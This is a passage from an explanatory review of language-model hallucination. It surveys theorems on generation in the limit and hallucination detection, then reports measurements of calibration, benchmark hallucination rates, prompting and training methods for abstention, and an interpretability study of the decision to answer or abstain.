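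Suzuki and colleagues prove that, with enough data, one training method can bring the probability of hallucination below any chosen level, whatever the truth is and whatever distribution the questions come from. The training questions must be drawn independently from the same distribution as later questions, and every training answer must be acceptable. Knowing in advance how much data is enough requires a limit on how often very long questions occur.

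The method is rote memorization, in which the model stores the training answers and gives an empty reply to any question it hasn't seen. With more data, the probability of an unseen question falls towards zero. Suzuki and colleagues count an empty reply as a hallucination, but it could equally count as an abstention. If it did, the model would never hallucinate under their conditions, and the theorem would be about how often the model answers.

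Memorization needs an enormous amount of data. With 26 letters and a space, there are more than 200 trillion possible texts of up to ten characters. Even for questions this short, the proof guarantees a hallucination rate below 1%, with 99% confidence, only for more than 10^19 training examples. Suzuki and colleagues also prove that no method can avoid this exponential growth in the data needed without further assumptions about language or the truth. They present the memorizer only as a tool for the proof.

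Suzuki and colleagues conclude that if hallucination is a problem in practice, the cause must be the data or the algorithm, including limits on computing power, and not the diagonal argument. This is right for questions from a fixed distribution. When many questions are new, the memorizer often fails, but the singleton rate already explains those failures without computability theory. An adversary who could choose the questions might still pick only those on which a model fails. Suzuki and colleagues acknowledge that whether a tiny error probability is acceptable depends on the application, and they note that the theory of data compression routinely treats such probabilities as negligible.

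### Producing valid statements without knowing the whole truth

A system that can choose what to say has an easier task than one that must answer every question. Kleinberg and Mullainathan study this easier task as a game in *Language Generation in the Limit* (2024). The valid strings form an infinite set K, such as all true statements or all grammatical sentences. K is one set on a possibly infinite list of candidates. The algorithm can check whether any string belongs to any candidate, but it doesn't know which candidate is K.

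An adversary shows the strings of K one at a time, in any order, and must eventually show every one. After each string, the algorithm outputs a string that the adversary hasn't shown. It gets no feedback on whether its outputs were valid. It succeeds, or *generates in the limit*, if it makes only finitely many errors.

Working out which candidate is K would be much harder. E. Mark Gold proved in 1967 that no algorithm can do this for some simple lists, and in 1980 Dana Angluin determined exactly which lists allow it. For example, suppose the candidates are all the sequences of equally spaced integers, both those with a smallest number and those that run forever in both directions. The adversary shows 0, 1, 2 and so on until the algorithm guesses "all integers from 0 up", which it must eventually do because that might be the right answer. The adversary then shows −1 and continues upwards until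 the algorithm guesses "all integers from −1 up", then does the same with −2, −3 and so on forever. Every integer is eventually shown, so the right answer is "all integers", and the algorithm guesses wrong infinitely often.

Generating valid numbers from the same list is easy. Once the algorithm has seen 5 and 8, it can safely output 11, 14, 17 and so on, because every candidate that contains 5 and 8 also contains those numbers.

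Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that an algorithm can generate in the limit for every list of infinite candidate sets. At step t, their algorithm considers the first t candidates and outputs a new string from the last *critical* one. A candidate is critical if it fits the examples and lies entirely inside every earlier candidate that also fits. Simply using the first candidate that fits the examples can fail, because that candidate may contain all of K and some falsehoods as well, in which case no example will ever rule it out.

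In the next table, the candidates are, in order, all positive integers, multiples of 3, even numbers, and multiples of 4. The true candidate is the even numbers, and the algorithm outputs the smallest number it hasn't been shown.

| Step | Number shown | Last critical candidate | Output | Valid? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4 | all positive integers | 1 | no |
| 2 | 12 | all positive integers | 1 | no |
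| 3 | 8 | even numbers | 2 | yes |
| 4 | 16 | multiples of 4 | 20 | yes |
| 5 | 2 | even numbers | 6 | yes |

This works in general because every candidate before K on the list either contains all of K or drops out when the adversary shows a string of K that the candidate lacks. There are only finitely many earlier candidates, so after some step all those that still fit contain K, and K is critical from then on. Any critical candidate later on the list lies inside K, so it is also safe to generate from, as *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) explains in its summary of the algorithm.

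The algorithm can't determine when it has made its last error. If the list of candidates is finite, a suitable algorithm makes no more errors after a fixed number of examples, but for an infinite list there may be no such number. The guarantee also requires the truth to be on a list the algorithm can consult, so nobody can invent a truth afterwards to contradict it.

### Validity against breadth

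At step 4 in the table, the algorithm restricted itself to multiples of 4, although all even numbers were valid. With an infinite list, it may keep moving to smaller and smaller sets, producing endless valid strings from a tiny part of K. A chatbot could similarly avoid errors by keeping to a few safe topics. Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare this to mode collapse, in which a generative model produces only a narrow range of outputs. They left open whether this loss of breadth is unavoidable, a question that *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (2024) examines.

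Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas showed in *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) and later work that generating with breadth is harder than generating valid strings, and in some cases as hard as identifying K. For example, suppose K is a set of integers, and the algorithm must eventually be able to produce every valid new string and no invalid one. After seeing 0, 1, 2 and so on, it must decide whether to include −1 among its possible outputs. Including −1 is an error if K is all integers from 0 up, but leaving it out loses breadth if K is all integers. The adversary that defeated identification can exploit this choice forever.

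Less demanding kinds of breadth are achievable. One way to measure breadth is to rank the strings of K, for example by importance, and calculate what share of the first n strings the algorithm ever produces. In earlier work, Kleinberg and Wei showed that for every countable collection of candidates (one whose members can be put in a numbered list), an algorithm can keep this share at about one half or more as n grows, while making only finitely many errors. No algorithm can guarantee more than half, even if it knows K, because the adversary can show about half the strings before the algorithm produces them.

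Good overall coverage can still leave large gaps. Kleinberg and Wei (2026), in *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation*, place strings in a space, much as language models arrange texts by meaning, and require good coverage in every sufficiently large region. For some countable collections of candidates, every algorithm that eventually stops making errors can be forced to leave large regions almost empty. A single algorithm can achieve the best possible local coverage for every candidate at once in one dimension, but this can be impossible in two or more, in which case a designer has to choose which candidates to favour.

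### Why detecting hallucinations requires labelled errors

A separate program might be able to detect whether a model hallucinates. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) studies a detector that is given examples from K and can check whether the model would output any given string. The detector must eventually settle on the correct answer to whether all the model's possible outputs are valid. The paper proves that this is possible for exactly those lists of candidates that allow identification.

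Suppose a model can output any integer, and the adversary shows the detector 0, 1, 2 and so on. If the true set is all integers from 0 up, the model hallucinates, so the detector must eventually report hallucination. Once it does, the adversary shows −1 and continues upwards until the detector reports hallucination again, then does the same with −2, −3 and so on forever. The true set is then all integers, so the model never hallucinates, but the detector has wrongly reported hallucination infinitely often.

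The difficulty disappears if the detector is also given false strings labelled as false. It can classify the model as sound until it finds a labelled falsehood that the model would output. As long as every string eventually appears with its label, the detector will catch any model that can produce a falsehood and never flag one that can't. Karbasi and colleagues see this as theoretical support for training with human feedback, which identifies a model's wrong outputs.

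Both results concern perfect detection given unlimited time. They don't rule out a detector that learns from correct examples alone and is usually right. They also don't establish how many labels a useful detector would need.

### How often a generator must be wrong

Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, change Kleinberg and Mullainathan's game to allow infinitely many errors and study how frequent they must be. An algorithm *β-generates* if, for every possible truth and every order of examples,

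$$\limsup_{t\to\infty}\frac{\text{errors in the first }t\text{ steps}}{t}\le\beta$$

In other words, the share of wrong outputs eventually stays below any level above β. When β = 0, this share must shrink towards zero, but the algorithm can keep making errors forever. For example, an algorithm that is wrong at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on satisfies the definition of 0-generation, even though it makes 1,000 errors in the first million steps and a million in the first trillion.

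Panigrahi and colleagues proved that for some collections of candidates, an algorithm can 0-generate, meaning that its long-run error rate is 0, but no algorithm can keep the number of errors finite. They also proved that for every β above 0, there is a collection for which the lowest long-run error rate an algorithm can guarantee is β. For example, an algorithm can keep its error rate to 30% on some collection but can't guarantee 29%.

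These collections are all uncountable, which means that not even an infinite numbered list could include every candidate. For countable collections, Kleinberg and Mullainathan's theorem already guarantees finitely many errors, so the long-run error rate is zero. In an extreme uncountable case, every infinite set of strings is a candidate. The adversary can then never show a string that the algorithm has output. The strings it shows form an infinite set, so that set is one of the candidates, and every output was wrong.

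Allowing more errors doesn't always increase breadth. Panigrahi and colleagues describe a collection for which an algorithm can generate with finitely many errors but can't guarantee covering more than a negligible share of K, no matter how many errors it is allowed.

The hierarchy shows that the lowest achievable error rate depends on which truths are possible. It doesn't give a rate for any actual language model, because nobody knows which collection of possible truths would describe the questions people ask, and because the theory lets the adversary show examples in the worst possible order.

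The final table compares the theorems. Every system in its last five rows, except the detector, is a generator that must output something at every step but can choose what to say.

| Theorem | Is abstention allowed? | Does it bound how often errors occur? | What it leaves possible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each model is wrong for some truth (Xu and colleagues) | no | no | being right about the actual truth, or abstaining |
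| No error-free system covers an inseparable pair (Imamura) | yes | no | making no errors, while abstaining on some questions in the pair |
| One truth defeats every computable model (Suzuki and colleagues) | no | no | errors that users almost never encounter |
| Memorization makes errors negligible (Suzuki and colleagues) | no; an empty reply counts as an error | yes, below any chosen level with enough data | failures on rare questions |
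| Generation in the limit (Kleinberg and Mullainathan) | no | finitely many errors, but no general limit on the number | narrow output |
| Breadth can be as hard as identification (Kalavasis and colleagues) | no | no | valid output from part of the truth |
| Local coverage can be forced to zero (Kleinberg and Wei) | no | finitely many errors | covering about half the truth overall |
| Detection is as hard as identification (Karbasi and colleagues) | no; the detector must give a verdict | no | detection with labelled errors, or imperfect detection |
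| Minimum error rates (Panigrahi and colleagues) | no | yes, for certain uncountable collections | finitely many errors for every countable collection |

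## What measurements of language models show

For several years, researchers have been measuring how often the models people use make false statements and how closely those models' confidence matches their accuracy. The worst-case theorems give no estimate of either.

### Calibration before and after later training

Multiple-choice questions make calibration easy to measure because the answer is a single letter, and the probability a model gives to that letter can serve as its confidence. Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022 that pretrained models were well calibrated on such questions. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 found that the model was also well calibrated on them after pretraining, but that later training had weakened its calibration.

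Training after pretraining can make a model's text probabilities overconfident, even if the model loses no knowledge. Suppose that, given what a model has learned, answer A has a 60% chance of being right and answer B has a 40% chance. Pretraining pushes the model towards probabilities of 60% and 40%, because those predict text best. Now suppose later training rewards only correct answers. A model that picks A 60% of the time and B 40% is right on 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of such questions, while one that always picks A is right on 60%. Later training therefore pushes the probability of A towards 100%, although A is still right only 60% of the time.

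*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) extended the comparison to free-text answers, where many wordings can have the same meaning. It grouped sampled answers by meaning, as semantic entropy does, and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. If 14 of 20 samples name the same city, the confidence is 70%. Pretrained models were again well calibrated. Later training with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, made calibration worse, and so did letting the model reason before answering. The paper's explanation is that pretraining calibrates a model over meanings only if the model can predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give each answer, and long reasoning makes this difficult.

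### How often current models guess

The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures guessing with 3,000 open-ended questions on business, health, law, software and other subjects. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines a "hallucination rate" as the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, including abstentions and partial answers. This differs from the share of answers that are false. A model that gets 90 of 100 questions right and 10 wrong has a rate of 100%. One that gets 10 right, gets 45 wrong and abstains on 45 has a rate of 50%, though it makes more than four times as many false statements.

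In autumn 2026, leading models' hallucination rates ranged from 4% to 59%. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) covers Google's two Gemini 4 models and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) covers GPT-6.2 Astra. The table's last two columns are calculated from the first two. Opus's accuracy is calculated from its hallucination rate and its net score (the percentage right minus the percentage wrong). Astra's accuracy was second only to that of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, so it must have been higher than Opus's.

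| Model and effort setting | Correct | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of all questions | Correct, of definite answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48% | 4% | 2% | 96% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | 11% | 5% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | about 65% | 50% | 17% | 79% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (max) | above 65% | 59% | below 21% | above 76% |

The effort settings control how much a model reasons before it answers. Each company has its own scale, so "high" for one model and "max" for another don't represent equivalent amounts of reasoning. "High" was the top setting available for Argon.

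Which model is best depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalized. Suppose a correct answer earns one point. Among the three models with a known accuracy, Opus has the highest total score if a wrong answer loses less than about 0.6 points, Carbon if it loses between about 0.6 and roughly 4, and Argon if it loses more. This comparison assumes that each model's answers stay the same whatever the penalty. A model told the penalty might abstain more, as models did in the open-rubric experiment.

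A low rate can also mean that a model has little knowledge and rarely attempts an answer. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, 1%, on an earlier leaderboard from Artificial Analysis. Abstaining on a question that a model would have answered correctly also lowers its rate, because the abstention adds to the denominator. A wrong answer may also be a repeated misconception that the model has no reason to doubt, rather than a guess.

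The firm's overall ranking of models now discourages guessing to some extent. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on this test makes up 10% of the ranking, and one minus the hallucination rate makes up another 5%. For a model with Carbon's results, answering one more question raises the combined score only if the chance of being right is above about 58%. For a model with Opus's results, the threshold is about 84%, mainly because Opus has a higher hallucination rate. Each extra correct answer removes a question from that rate's denominator, which raises the rate and offsets some of the gain in accuracy. The offset is larger when the rate is already high. This is the kind of penalty that Kalai and colleagues want in the main benchmarks, but it is odd because the threshold depends on how well the model does on the other questions.

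Some newer models guess much less than earlier ones. When the test was new, only four of 40 models gave more right answers than wrong ones, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. The leader, Gemini 3 Pro, had a hallucination rate of 88%. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports that the next version cut this by 38 percentage points. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that Argon had a rate of 15% on the last version of the test before the October 2026 update, with accuracy only 5 points below Gemini 3.1 Pro's.

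The singleton bound applies to a model whose text still imitates its training distribution, and a model that leaves half of all questions unanswered has moved far from that distribution. Since Argon may abstain, no theorem sets a minimum above zero for its 2% of wrong answers. It is unknown how many more questions Argon could answer without making more errors. The theory gives no figure, since the number would depend on what the model has learned and how well it can tell which answers are right.

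### Telling a model what an error costs

One way to reduce guessing without training is to put the scoring rule in the prompt, as Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) did in *I-CALM*. They told the model that a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and "I don't know" earns 0.4. They also asked for its confidence and gave it a few principles, such as not making assumptions without evidence. When the model abstained, they made it give its best guess, which showed whether abstaining had avoided an error or withheld a correct answer.

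The table gives results for OpenAI's GPT-5 mini on PopQA, a set of questions that includes many obscure facts.

| Prompt | Answered | Right, of all questions | Wrong, of all questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Question only | 97% | 45% | 52% |
| Told to say "I don't know" when uncertain | 29% | 23% | 6% |
| I-CALM | 56% | 36% | 20% |

With the simple instruction, the model abstained so often that it kept only 47% of the answers it would have got right. With I-CALM, it kept 81% of them and abstained on 64% of the questions it would have got wrong. Even a system that estimated its chance of being right exactly on every question would not generally reach 100% on both measures, because some answers with a 50% chance of being right turn out right and others turn out wrong.

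But GPT-5 mini didn't follow the stated rule very well. With these payoffs, answering is better than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above 70%, so a model that applied the rule with calibrated confidence would be right on more than 70% of the questions it answered. GPT-5 mini was right on 64.5% of them and earned an average of 0.29 points per answer, less than it would have earned by always abstaining.

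The stated confidence was still useful. When Zong and colleagues showed only the 56% of GPT-5 mini's answers with the highest confidence, 32% of the displayed answers were wrong, compared with 36% under I-CALM, though the confidence was less well calibrated (an average calibration error of 0.17, compared with 0.10). Simply permitting models to abstain had much less predictable effects. With the same instruction, GPT-5 mini answered 29% of the questions and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model answered 0.2%.

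### Training a model to know when to answer

Training can reward stated confidence directly. Damani and colleagues (2025) have a model state a confidence q with each answer, and they subtract its squared error from the usual reward for being correct. If the answer has a chance p of being right, the expected reward is

$$p-\left[p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2\right]$$

This is highest when q = p, where it equals p². The model therefore does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating the true probability that it is right.

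Some proper scoring rules fail in this role. If the reward for being correct is still 1 but the penalty is logarithmic, the model loses −ln q when it is right and −ln(1 − q) when it is wrong. An honest answer with a 60% chance of being right then has an expected reward of 0.6 − 0.67 = −0.07. The model could get zero by giving an absurd answer with 0% confidence, which is perfectly calibrated but useless. The squared penalty avoids this because the expected reward is p², which is never negative and rises with p.

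Other researchers reward models for abstaining. One method, TruthRL, gives different rewards for correct answers, abstentions and errors. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (October 2026), Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues asked whether it is better to train the answering model this way or to leave it unchanged and train a separate component to check its answers. They used Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, and quiz questions from the TriviaQA collection. With a required confidence of τ, a correct answer scored 1 − τ, a wrong one −τ and an abstention 0.

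The first approach used reinforcement learning in twelve runs, covering four variants with three random seeds each. Training used thresholds of 60%, 75% and 90%, while the main tests used 65% and 85%, so a model couldn't succeed by memorizing how to behave at each threshold. In a control variant, the prompts stated varying thresholds but the rewards always used 75%, to test whether tying the reward to the stated threshold helps. None of the variants brought consistent gains. Each run used only 504 questions, so this is weak evidence against reinforcement learning with more data or computing power.

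In the second approach, the original model answered every question, and the system showed an answer only if its estimated chance of being right was above τ. The simplest way to estimate this chance, a method from Kadavath and colleagues, was to ask the model whether its answer was true and compare the probabilities of the words "True" and "False". Terven and colleagues rescaled this score using 500 questions with known answers. The alternative was a learned selector, a copy of the model lightly retrained on 8,000 of the original model's answers to 2,000 questions, with each answer marked right or wrong.

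| TriviaQA, both test thresholds combined | Rescaled self-assessment | Learned selector |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answered | 20.2% | 30.9% |
| Wrong, of answers given | 23.0% | 14.5% |
| Right, of all questions | 15.6% | 26.4% |
| Wrong, of all questions | 4.6% | 4.5% |

The selector displayed about 11 more correct answers per hundred questions, with no increase in wrong ones. Better calibration alone would probably not have achieved this, because rescaling a score leaves the answers in the same order. The selector seems to have improved refinement instead. The same model wrote the answers in both cases, so the original system withheld many correct answers that a better selector could have identified.

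### Where the decision to answer is made

A model can have information about its own ignorance and fail to act on it. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines how this happens in ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The study used three sets of questions. Some of the questions could not be answered, either because they had no definite answer or because the accompanying text lacked the necessary information.

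Just before a model writes its first word, it scores every possible token. Nguyen and colleagues took the highest score among tokens that begin an ordinary answer and subtracted the highest score among tokens that begin a phrase such as "Insufficient evidence". The sign of this difference correctly predicted whether the model would answer (positive) or abstain (negative) 97.6% of the time.

Answerable questions had a larger margin than unanswerable ones from the same set in about 81% of comparisons, averaged over the models and question sets. But the margin was still positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for the best model to 41% for the worst. A positive margin means that the likeliest opening of an answer was more probable than the likeliest opening of an abstention. In one example the margin was 3.25, which means the answer's opening was about 26 times as probable.

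The margin is roughly a sum of contributions from the model's many components, so researchers can test which components matter. Nguyen and colleagues attached an adjustable gate to each component and trained the gates to separate answerable questions from unanswerable ones. They did this once with added pressure to open every gate and once with added pressure to close every gate. The important components were those whose gates resisted the pressure, a median of 5.2% of the total. Across models, components in earlier layers shifted the margin toward answering, and components in later layers shifted it back too little to reverse the effect.

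Making the components that favour abstention up to a thousand times stronger barely reduced the number of unsupported answers. A small separate network, which took the activity of the important components as input and learned from labelled examples when to abstain, worked better. Its decisions were right 12.2 percentage points more often than decisions based on the margin, and it wrongly abstained 2.5 times less often. The components therefore contained some information about whether a question could be answered that was lost when the model added up their contributions.

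Nguyen and colleagues conclude that hallucination is a failure of control rather than of knowledge. That fits their examples, in which the questions have no answer and more knowledge wouldn't supply one. It fits less well when a question has an answer that the model never learned, such as an obscure person's birthday. The model then also lacks knowledge, and better control could only make it abstain instead of giving a wrong date.

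### Results on new questions

Argon gave wrong answers to about 62 of the 3,000 test questions, or 2%. If users' questions came from the same source as the test's, its share of wrong answers would almost certainly be within about half a percentage point of that figure. But users' questions come from other sources, and even modest changes in the questions can affect the results.

How prone to guessing a model appears can depend on the version of the test. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) updated its test by removing questions that had become too easy or were public, adding new ones, and revising some that were ambiguous or wrong. Argon's hallucination rate fell from 15% to 4%, while that of GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, hardly changed, from 51% to 50%. Part of the reason may be that when a model makes few real errors, faulty questions account for a larger share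 of its recorded errors.

Learned abstention has had mixed results on unfamiliar questions. Damani and colleagues found that their training improved calibration on kinds of question it didn't include, and the small network of Nguyen and colleagues improved decisions on question sets outside its training data. But when Terven and colleagues tested their TriviaQA selector on 500 questions from another collection, NQ-Open, without adjusting it, it scored below a system that never answers, though it still did better than the rescaled self-assessment.

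Some of the shortfall on NQ-Open could come from the grading, which accepted only answers that matched a reference list and may have rejected correct ones. Terven and colleagues had people review part of the grading, and this supported the TriviaQA result, but they consider reliable abstention across different sets of questions an unsolved problem. Both collections consist of short factual questions in English, so switching between them is a mild change compared with what a widely used model faces.

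Terven and colleagues cite earlier work by Kamath and colleagues, whose error predictor benefited from training on some questions from outside its original source. This approach requires developers to anticipate what kinds of unfamiliar questions will come up and to collect graded answers to them in advance.
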